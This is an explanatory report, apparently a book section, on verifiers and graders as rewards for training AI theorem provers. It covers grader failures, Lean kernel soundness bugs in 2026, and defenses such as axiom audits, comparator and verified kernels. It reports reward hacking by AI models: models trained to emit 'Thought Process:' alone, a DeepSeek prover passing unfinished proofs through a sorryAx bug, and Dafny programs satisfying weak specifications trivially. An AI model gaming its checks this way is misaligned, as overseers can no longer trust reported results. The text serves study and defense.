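According to Gupta and Joshi, answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. When such a checker accepts a mathematical answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time, but on average these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. More fundamentally, they don't examine the reasoning, so a model can guess the answer, or make two mistakes that cancel out, and still earn full reward. They also don't work when the task is to prove a theorem, because there is no final answer to compare.

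Another language model can grade a whole written proof, but such graders tend to err by accepting wrong work, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct work. On one set of problems, Cai and colleagues found that a model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while an answer checker accepted none. Zhao and colleagues found that some graders approve a response that is just a colon. When they trained a model against a grader that readily approved responses containing phrases typical of careful reasoning, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:" with no solution.

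Lean can also help with problems that have no stored answer. Chen and colleagues had a model answer each question several times, translated its most common answer into a formal statement, and used a Lean proof to decide whether the answer deserved a reward. This worked about as well as training with the correct answers. One model averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks with the Lean-based rewards and 35.56 with the correct answers. The translation is the weak point, and only 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct.

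A model can improve during training even when its reward is inaccurate. Shao and colleagues gave one model random rewards, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why, and one possibility is that the first model had already seen the test problems.

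### Olympiad results without Lean, and what they mean for formal rewards

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language and worked within the contest's time limits, whereas AlphaProof had needed days per problem a year earlier.

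ByteDance's systems also proved five of the six problems from 2025, four in Lean and one with a separate program for geometry. Some of the proofs required their most compute-intensive method, which runs for days. *Seed-Prover* had justified using Lean partly on the grounds that proofs written in ordinary language are hard to check automatically, or even by hand. The gold-medal results suggested that developers could train models to write rigorous proofs despite this difficulty.

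*Seed-Prover 1.5* discusses the objection that formal proving has become unnecessary. DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned to write informal proofs from a model grader's rewards, had scored nearly perfectly on the 2024 Putnam Competition. AlphaProof, even with its largest allowance of computation, had solved only 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average. If models can write reliable proofs in ordinary language, requiring them to use Lean seems to add work for little benefit.

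They reply that in Lean a model can try things freely and always get accurate feedback. The evidence on graders supports this argument. A grader that works well at the start of training may do worse once the model has learned what the grader scores highly, while Lean's standard for a proof doesn't depend on the style of the text. But DeepSeekMath-V2 shows that a carefully trained grader can be good enough for competition problems.

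The argument about capability has weakened since then. In 2026 several systems solved all of PutnamBench in Lean, and Leanstral cut the cost of solving most problems to a few dollars. But general-purpose models contributed to this progress, and Seed-Prover 1.5 starts from informal proofs and translates them into Lean, so the results don't show that formal rewards were responsible for all of the improvement.

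The objection that formal rewards are too narrow is harder to answer. These rewards require a formal statement and a library that contains the relevant mathematics. ByteDance built its separate geometry program because Lean's support for geometry was insufficient. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is clear, interesting or useful to a reader. Most of what people ask language models to do can't be stated as a theorem.

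Seed-Prover 1.5 combines Lean with a model grader. One part of the system learns to write proof sketches made of unproved lemmas. Lean can confirm that the lemmas together imply the theorem, but not that they are true or easier to prove than the theorem. The system therefore also uses language models to look for false lemmas and grade the sketch. A sketch earns +1 only if it has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and gets a grade of at least 0.7. Otherwise it earns −1.

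## 2025 and 2026: Accepted proofs that did not show what was wanted

Even when Lean's kernel works perfectly, a reward can go to a proof that doesn't show what was wanted. Sometimes the software around the kernel counts an unfinished proof as finished. In other cases the proof is complete, but the statement it proves differs from what the statement's author meant.

### Missing steps that passed as proofs

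Lean turns the placeholder `sorry` into `sorryAx`, an axiom that supplies a proof of any proposition at all, so the kernel accepts even this:

```
theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
```

The kernel works correctly when it accepts such a proof, because it checks whether the term has the right type, and given the axiom, the term does. Other parts of Lean print a warning that the proof uses `sorry`, and a program that computes rewards has to look for the warning or for the word itself.

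In Lean 4.9.0, a tactic that searches the library for a useful lemma could, under certain conditions, leave a goal unproved and fill the gap with `sorryAx` without the usual warning. Ren and colleagues reported in 2025 that the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes exploited this fault on PutnamBench.

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much this inflated the model's results. They used the command `#print axioms`, which ignores both the text of a proof and Lean's warnings. It goes through the finished proof term and everything the term depends on, and lists every axiom it finds. For one accepted proof, the list was:

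```
[propext, sorryAx, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

Three of these are Lean's standard axioms, but `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing. In the sequence 2, 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16, 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and so on, each number is 2 raised to the power of the one before. The theorem is that for every n from 2 upwards, the nth number and the one before it leave the same remainder when divided by n. For n = 3, for example, 16 and 4 both leave 1. The model's proof looked like an ordinary induction, but part of the inductive step had no proof. Testing the theorem on examples would not have revealed the problem, because the theorem is true.

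Bodla and Yang compared two ways of using the model. In plain sampling, it writes separate attempts at the whole proof. In their tree search, models first propose steps in English, and the search gives more attempts to the plans that do well. The table shows how many of the 659 PutnamBench problems the model appeared to solve, and how many remained after the audit.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Left after the audit | Removed |
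|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Between 31% and 44% of the apparent successes were unfinished proofs. With plain sampling, increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but actually solved only one more.

The tree search favours plans whose proofs pass the check, so false successes could lead it to produce more false successes. Bodla and Yang consider this possible but do not attribute the higher counts to the search.

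The audit covered every accepted proof from three provers on four benchmarks, two of them in physics. The small versions of Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover had no false successes, and DeepSeek's model had them only on PutnamBench. DeepSeek's model was trained by reinforcement learning with Lean's verdict as the reward. If the software used in training missed the same gaps, unfinished proofs earned full reward, which could explain why the model kept writing them. The audit can't confirm this because it covered only finished models. It also didn't include the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's model, which solved the 49 problems listed in the previous section.

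The fault also outlasted Lean 4.9.0. Bodla and Yang used version 4.15.0, and the same kind of proof still passed.

Developers can prevent this by rewarding a proof only if the list contains no axioms beyond the three standard ones. AlphaProof's final check already applied this rule, which also rejects proofs that rely on compiled code or on an axiom the model has added. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends checking them with a stricter tool, `comparator`, which the next section describes.

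### Statements that are wrong or too weak

The Lean Language Reference points out that no check in Lean, including an axiom audit, can show whether the theorem is the one its author intended.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The following code, adapted from his, looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as a definition:

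```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's theorem is about positive numbers, so the code should have required a, b and c to be greater than 0. As written, the statement is false, and its disproof is a very short program:

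```
fun f => f 0 0 0 3 p q  :  FermatsLastTheorem → ⊥
```

Here p is a proof that 3 ≤ 3, and q is a proof that 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The program takes a supposed proof f of the statement and applies it to the counterexample, which gives a proof that 0³ + 0³ ≠ 0³. Since "not equal" means that equality implies falsehood, applying this proof to q gives a proof of falsehood.

Lean accepted the definition because it type-checked as a proposition, as any other meaningful statement about numbers would, whether true or false.

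This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the statement, so anyone who tries will eventually notice. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous, since the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered statement requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the target equals 0. Subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would otherwise be negative, so this condition holds even when the sum is smaller than the target. For the target 20, the primes 3 and 3 qualify because (3 + 3) − 20 = 0, and they qualify for every other even number from 6 upwards in the same way. Six kernel checks correctly accepted a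 proof of this altered statement. Karazoupis tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 and 3 added up to the target only for 6.

Accidental errors of this kind also occur in the benchmarks that researchers use to compare provers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports an audit of five benchmarks, including miniF2F and ProofNet. Some formal statements leave out part of the original problem, so a prover gets credit without solving the whole problem. One leaves out the assumption that a space is finite-dimensional, which makes the theorem false. Other statements use natural numbers where the original has integers, or contain assumptions that nothing can satisfy. These errors can make a prover look better or worse than it is.

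Software changes also affect scores. Bodla and Yang cite a study by Gu and colleagues that tested the same version of Goedel-Prover-V2 with two versions of Mathlib. With the newer version, the prover's miniF2F score fell from 90% to 80%, and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved fell from 86 to 75.

### Training on weak specifications

AlphaProof learned from mistranslated problems without harm because its task was to prove or disprove each formal statement as written. A wrong statement matters much more when developers want a useful program.

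In experiments with the programming language Dafny, Tan first trained models on programming tasks with formal specifications and rewarded programs that the verifier accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan then found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended tasks. He calls this specification hacking.

The following invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the specification requires only that the numbers in the result are in order:

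```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the specification. The program below it ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification on every input, and the verifier correctly accepts it. A better specification would also require the result to contain the same numbers as the input.

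A single unit test would catch this program, since sorting 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3.

Tan then removed the weak tasks and trained on the rest, letting the model revise its programs after seeing the verifier's messages. This produced the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% described earlier. Because the tasks and the training method both changed, the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% does not measure how much of the first result came from hacking.

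Writing good specifications can be hard even for experts. Tan mentions the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a result by the mathematician Peter Scholze, in which a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean.

### Four questions about a proof "checked in Lean"

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers containing new mathematical results. Its models had worked for an average of three hours on each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems. In his Xena Project post a month later, Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any such code, especially if an AI system wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four, which in slightly shortened form are:

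1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

**Matching the statement.** Buzzard found that in about 38 of the 290 cases, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive but not the headline result. Another mathematician, posting as theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

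OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers, and never claimed that it always proved the main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished when the company decided to publish. A paper's main result may therefore be unchecked even if the paper comes with Lean code.

Reading a statement can take seconds or weeks, depending on its definitions. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts.

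The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. Finite groups describe the symmetries of finite structures, and all of them can be built from simple groups. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's system proved the theorem in Lean in 2026. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 of those lines, which define the groups on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

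He argues that the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a programmer had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this argument doesn't rule out every error. If the list contained an extra group by mistake, or if the definition of "simple" were too narrow, the theorem could still be provable but would be weaker than intended.

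Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on 4 September 2026. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. For comparison, Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines, and Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has 500,000 lines and took about 20 years of human work.

When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine the code, he ran it in a sandbox, an isolated part of his computer, because unknown code could in theory delete his files. The computer soon ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. He concluded that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics", a verdict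 repeated in a discussion posted by jlebar (2026).

Code can compile without proving its theorem, as happened with DeepSeek proofs that contained hidden gaps. Listing the axioms each proof depends on reveals these gaps.

**Exploiting the kernel.** In 2026, a false proof of a mathematical claim also exploited a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the bug, and the next section covers this case.

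For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet answered all four questions when Buzzard wrote his post. He had no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail. OpenAI had to retract three papers because of a sign error, and those three were among the papers without Lean code.

Faster formalization makes the first question more pressing. Hales mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, and he imagines the next trillion lines of such code. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalization but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. If many later theorems use a wrong definition, each may mean something other than its author intended.

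Lean statements may not be difficult to read for mathematicians who know the subject. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can guide the definitions and statements while an AI system writes the Lean code. About 10 hours of classes were enough for Taylor to check confidently that AI systems had correctly formalized Taylor's own papers, though it helped that Taylor already knew the intended theorems.

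### Does a checked theorem mean the written proof is right?

Even if all four questions have satisfactory answers, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the written one. This became controversial after OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result on 8 September 2026. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI proved that their solutions can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. It published a written proof and a Lean version.

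In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean version does not establish that the written proof is correct. They distinguish two tasks that people call autoformalization, and Lean can confirm success only in the first. In that task, someone has already translated the theorem correctly, and an AI system has to produce a Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the system must also translate the written argument faithfully, including its definitions and intermediate results.

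They illustrate this with the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 and the claim that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but they wrote a wrong proof that used the wrong factors:

```
wrong factors     (x − 1)(x + 1)²
right factors     (x − 1)²(x + 1)
```

The first line gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. With the right factors, the claim is easy to prove, because a square is never negative and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave the wrong proof to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version of the same argument. The model found the right factors and returned a correct Lean proof. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance of the new proof as a check of the original would have missed the original's error.

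The result follows from how such systems work. The system revises its proof until Lean accepts it, so if the written argument contains an error, the system has to depart from that argument to succeed. A reward that depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof would also encourage this, because the reward is the same whether the system translates the argument or replaces it with a better one.

Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between the written and Lean versions of the Navier-Stokes proof. One written lemma concerns a function F and a second function obtained from F by solving an equation. It bounds the first m derivatives of the second function using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean lemma needs m + 5.

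Both proofs break F into waves and add up their contributions, which shrink as the frequency rises. The written proof uses contributions that shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which is fast enough for the sum to be finite. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power, which requires the extra derivative, so it proves a weaker lemma than the one in the paper.

The written proof and the Lean proof also differ in how they argue that a solution is unique. The written proof bounds the effect of pressure using a measure of the size of the difference between two solutions. The Lean proof uses another method to derive a different bound, which also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place.

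These differences do not undermine the final theorem in Lean, since Lean checked that its own lemmas were strong enough. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim that the written proof is wrong. Their objection is to using the code as evidence for the written proof. The disagreement becomes clearer if one separates three claims:

| Claim | What is needed to support it |
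|---|---|
| The formal theorem is proved | a complete Lean proof, acceptable axioms and a reliable checker |
| The theorem in the paper is true | all of that, and a formal statement that matches the paper's |
| The written proof is right | a check of the written argument itself |

The second claim is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. But mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods and reuse individual lemmas. Someone who relied on the paper's four-derivative bound could not cite the Lean code as support, because the Lean lemma proves only the five-derivative version. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other.

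They also argue more generally that faithful translation is even harder than determining whether any given program stops, which no program can do. This is partly because resolving an ambiguity can require solving a hard mathematical problem. For instance, the phrase "the smallest solution of this equation" refers to a number only if the equation has a solution, and for some kinds of equation no program can always determine whether it does. This result rules out a program that translates every possible text faithfully. A person or a program might still translate a particular paper faithfully, just as it is possible to prove that a particular program stops.

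AI systems can also help find mistranslations. When asked to compare the written Navier-Stokes proof with the Lean code, GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two differences in just over three minutes. Bastounis and colleagues still had to check both proofs by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

Some researchers try to check written proofs one step at a time, so that the Lean proof is less likely to depart from the original. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats a Lean result as strong evidence about a step only if the formal statement concerns that step and expresses the same claim. *LeanSide* (2026) applies step-by-step checking to students' proofs, where silently repairing a mistake would hide the error the check is meant to find. In its user studies, experts reviewed 137 proofs, of which 56 were correct, 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps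 but were incomplete. The experts judged separately whether the system had translated each step faithfully and whether its verdict on the step was right.

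## 2026: Errors in the proof checkers and how they were answered

The last of Buzzard's four questions was whether a proof exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. For a long time this was mostly a theoretical worry. According to Carneiro, nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3 in its entire release history. Such a bug is worse than the errors in the previous section, because it can allow a proof of falsehood, from which every other statement follows, and an axiom audit may show nothing unusual.

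In March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, guided by experts, searched for bugs of this kind and found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq but none in Lean's official kernel. The result was encouraging for Lean, but the search could have missed bugs. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug in the official kernel that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. A more serious case followed three days later.

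### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, it is halved, and if it is odd, it is multiplied by 3 and 1 is added. The same rule is then applied to the result, and so on. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing has found no counterexample.

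On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and the official kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of falsehood and reported the bug. According to de Moura, the developers had a fix ready an hour later, and they released a corrected version the same day.

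The bug was in how the kernel treats inductive types, whose definitions can be nested. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees, so the definition of `Tree` uses `List Tree`. To handle this, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of `List` made for trees.

Some types have a phantom parameter, which doesn't appear in any of their members. For instance, a type of measurements might have the unit as a parameter even though each member is just a number. When the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it left out phantom parameters, so it never checked what the user had supplied for them. Someone could put a wrongly typed expression there and use it to make the kernel accept a proof of falsehood.

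De Moura describes this as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The theory requires every argument to have the right type, even if it is unused, and the kernel's code left out one of these checks. Carneiro's consistency proof covers only what the rules allow, so it did not protect against a kernel that failed to apply them.

An ordinary definition could not trigger the bug, because Lean's elaborator checks the argument before it reaches the kernel. The disproof sent its definition directly to the kernel using metaprogramming, which is code that runs inside Lean and can construct definitions and proofs.

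Nanoda did check the argument, but the older version had an unrelated bug. An expression that takes one part out of a record, as `first` does with a pair, also names the record's type, and nanoda didn't check that name. The disproof had an expression of this kind in the place that the official kernel skipped, and nanoda wrongly accepted it.

Jeremy Chen had reported the bug in nanoda, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find the kernel bug.

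Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the kernel's. It therefore could not have served as an independent check for this bug.

Some people proposed removing or restricting metaprogramming. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled proof files directly or modify the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions however they reach it.

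### OpenAI's search for more bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel for errors with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. In his first postmortem, published on 1 August, de Moura lists six resulting fixes and says nanoda caught all the errors.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of the six errors as soundness problems and one as a possible soundness problem. The other two were not known to affect soundness. Most of the six worked only inside the running Lean process, so exporting the proof and checking it again with the official kernel would have stopped them. One survived the export, but a second, independently written kernel caught it.

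The search continued, and on 21 August a new release fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove a false statement. Selsam had reported all three using OpenAI's internal models, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). On 24 August, de Moura published a second postmortem about this "kernel soundness bug hunt".

**Remembered comparisons.** The kernel can confirm that x equals y and that y equals z but fail to confirm that x equals z. To save time, it stored expressions it had found equal in a common group. So once it had confirmed the first two equations, it also accepted the third, which it would have rejected if it had checked it alone.

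In Lean's theory, x equals z, so the kernel was correct to accept the equation. The bug was that its result now depended on what it had compared before. With a carefully constructed input, this produced a recursion rule whose type did not match what it computed, which made it possible to prove a falsehood. An OpenAI agent wrote two different exploits based on this bug, and nanoda rejected both.

Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal, so a program must not extract data from them. To enforce this, the kernel has to work out which expressions are propositions. When this calculation got stuck, the kernel treated the expression as a non-proposition instead of rejecting it. The restriction then didn't apply, and a contradiction could be proved.

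Nanoda accepted this false proof too. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the developers say they believe lean4lean does not have the bug.

**An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime, the software that supports running Lean programs, counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free the object's memory when none remain. The counter had only 32 bits, so billions of references to the same object could make it overflow. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the official kernel use memory that the runtime had already freed, and turn this into a proof of falsehood. Nanoda doesn't use Lean's runtime, so the bug did not affect it.

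The official kernel also uses the GMP library for arithmetic with large numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included one of those versions. Lean now requires a newer version. The developers also added checks on the kernel's own work. For example, the kernel generates a recursion rule for each new inductive type and now checks that the rule's result has the type the rule declares.

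### A false proof that relied on running a program

Shortly after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the security company Trail of Bits published a much shorter "proof" that relied on a bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows it with the blue check marks that Lean's editor displays next to a proved theorem. The company had found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

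This time the error was outside the kernel, in a low-level Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a very short piece at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gave the empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Ordinary evaluation could therefore prove that the piece was empty, while native evaluation could prove that the same piece contained "a truly marvelous proof". Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction, as would any other statement.

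An axiom audit detects this proof because the proof relies on native evaluation. The Collatz disproof did not need native evaluation, since the error was in the type checking itself.

### Comparator and the Kernel Arena

Lean's developers recommend a tool called `comparator` for proofs that may be deliberately misleading. The Lean Language Reference names "unaligned AI" among the high-risk uses, next to proof competitions with large prizes. The tool works as follows:

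1. Someone trusted writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of a proof.
2. The person or AI system being tested submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer.
4. It exports the finished proof term as data and takes it out of the sandbox.
5. It confirms that the statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that every selected kernel accepts the proof.

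The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Such a program could change the meaning of a symbol in the theorem, add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or damage the user's system. The export keeps only the proof term, which the kernels check without running any of those programs. If the solution redefined "+" to make the theorem easier, the comparison with the challenge would reveal the change.

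These precautions did not stop the Collatz bug. The faulty definition was part of the exported proof, so the official kernel repeated the error outside the sandbox. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned users that the bug also got past comparator, and recommended updating nanoda as well as Lean. Comparator's online version now runs nanoda by default, and a `--paranoid` option runs several kernels.

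Users still have to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator's own code and the statement in the challenge file. They also have to trust that no error affects all the selected kernels at once. Comparator can't check proofs that use native evaluation, because the external kernels have no access to Lean's compiler.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests the kernels themselves. In late November 2026, it ran 36 checkers, some of them variants of one another, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The checkers were written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Nine accepted at least one invalid proof. The official kernel and nanoda accepted none, but developers add tests for bugs that people have already found and fixed, including the Collatz bug, so a perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker has no undiscovered bugs.

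### Kernels with a proof of consistency

Another response was to prove that a kernel works. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean 4.35.0 would come with four kernels besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. A single command checks a project with all of them and also runs a variant of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

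Con-leche is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In this model, as in Carneiro's, a false proposition is the empty set, so an accepted proof of falsehood would give that set a member, which is impossible.

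Carneiro's original result was about Lean's rules. The new theorem is about a program that applies them, so it excludes coding mistakes such as the missing check in the Collatz case. It still depends on several things:

- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner showing that ordinary set theory can be translated into a type theory of Lean's kind, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency.
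- **The kernel that checked the proof.** This was the official kernel, whose bugs were the reason for the project. The proof was not written to exploit those bugs, and other kernels can recheck it, so a false acceptance seems unlikely.
- **The compiler and the runtime.** The theorem is about con-leche's source code, while the computer runs a compiled version. The overflowing counter in August was an error in the runtime, and proving a kernel's algorithm correct does not exclude errors there.

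Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, guards against bugs in the compiler and the runtime. Breitner used AI to write the translation and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that it follows con-leche's algorithm. A false proof would have to get past both kernels, and their different compilers and runtimes are very unlikely to share a bug.

The verified kernel checks Mathlib with about 31% fewer machine instructions than the official kernel, and finishes in about 100 seconds with eight threads. In the Arena, con-leche and con-ron each declined three invalid proofs and six valid ones, and accepted no invalid proofs. If developers used them in training, a model would occasionally get no reward for a correct proof.

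De Moura expects the verification of lean4lean to finish within a few months. At the time of the Collatz disproof, the verification did not cover inductive types, where the bug was. He thinks completing this part would have exposed the bug.

### Are stored proof terms worth the trouble?

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) appeared five days after Kumar published the disproof and used the case to argue against storing proof terms. Paulson's own system, Isabelle, follows the LCF design, which does not need them. He pointed out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and made three main criticisms.

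Paulson considers stored proofs unnecessary, because Milner's protected types already prevent anything outside the kernel from creating a theorem. He compared keeping proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Nanoda, for example, had accepted the Collatz disproof.

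His third criticism is about the size of kernels. In set theory or in HOL's simple type theory, developers derive inductive types and recursive functions from a few principles. This is laborious, but it happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation can't cause a contradiction. Systems with proof terms tend to build these features into the kernel. Paulson attributes several of Rocq's soundness bugs to its kernel's handling of recursive functions and pattern matching.

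De Moura published his first postmortem two days later. He doesn't mention Paulson, but he defends proof terms on the grounds that a kernel can check them in a separate process from the software that produced them. The recommended way of handling untrusted proofs depends on this separation, and a system that keeps only the theorem has no proof to export for such a check.

| Error in the official kernel or its runtime | What nanoda did |
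|---|---|
| Collatz, July | the week-old version accepted the proof through another bug, already fixed in the current version |
| six errors in the postmortem of 1 August | caught all six |
| remembered comparisons, August | rejected both exploits |
| data taken from a proof, August | accepted the false proof |
| overflowing counter, August | not affected |

By late August, nanoda had rejected false proofs that the official kernel accepted, so this record no longer supports the view that independent checkers never help. But people and AI systems found these errors by searching for them, and nanoda rejected the proofs only afterwards. The record still has no example of a second checker exposing a false theorem that someone submitted in good faith. The table also shows that two separately written kernels can share a mistake.

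Paulson's criticism of large kernels is well supported, since several of the bugs involved inductive types and the recursion rules that Lean's kernel generates for them. But it applies more to Lean's logic than to stored proofs. Metamath stores complete proofs and has a very simple checker, and an LCF kernel can record its inferences. Lean also keeps some work outside its kernel by having the elaborator translate recursive functions into basic recursion rules. Paulson is not sure why dependent type theories build so much in, and supposes that the reason is technical. A smaller logic would also not have prevented the overflowing counter or the errors in GMP.

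Verification doesn't settle the dispute either. Paulson mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, so developers can verify an LCF kernel as well.

Proofs take a lot of space to store. The exported copy of Mathlib in the Kernel Arena takes up 5.9 gigabytes. De Moura acknowledges that the current method of external checking does not scale to the largest AI-generated projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. His team is working on more compact formats and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

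The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) had suggested a position between these two. In this view, the important thing is being able to communicate proofs efficiently and verify them, which a system can do without storing every step. Coq's proof terms already omit some steps, such as the long calculations in Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem.

### What checker errors mean for training

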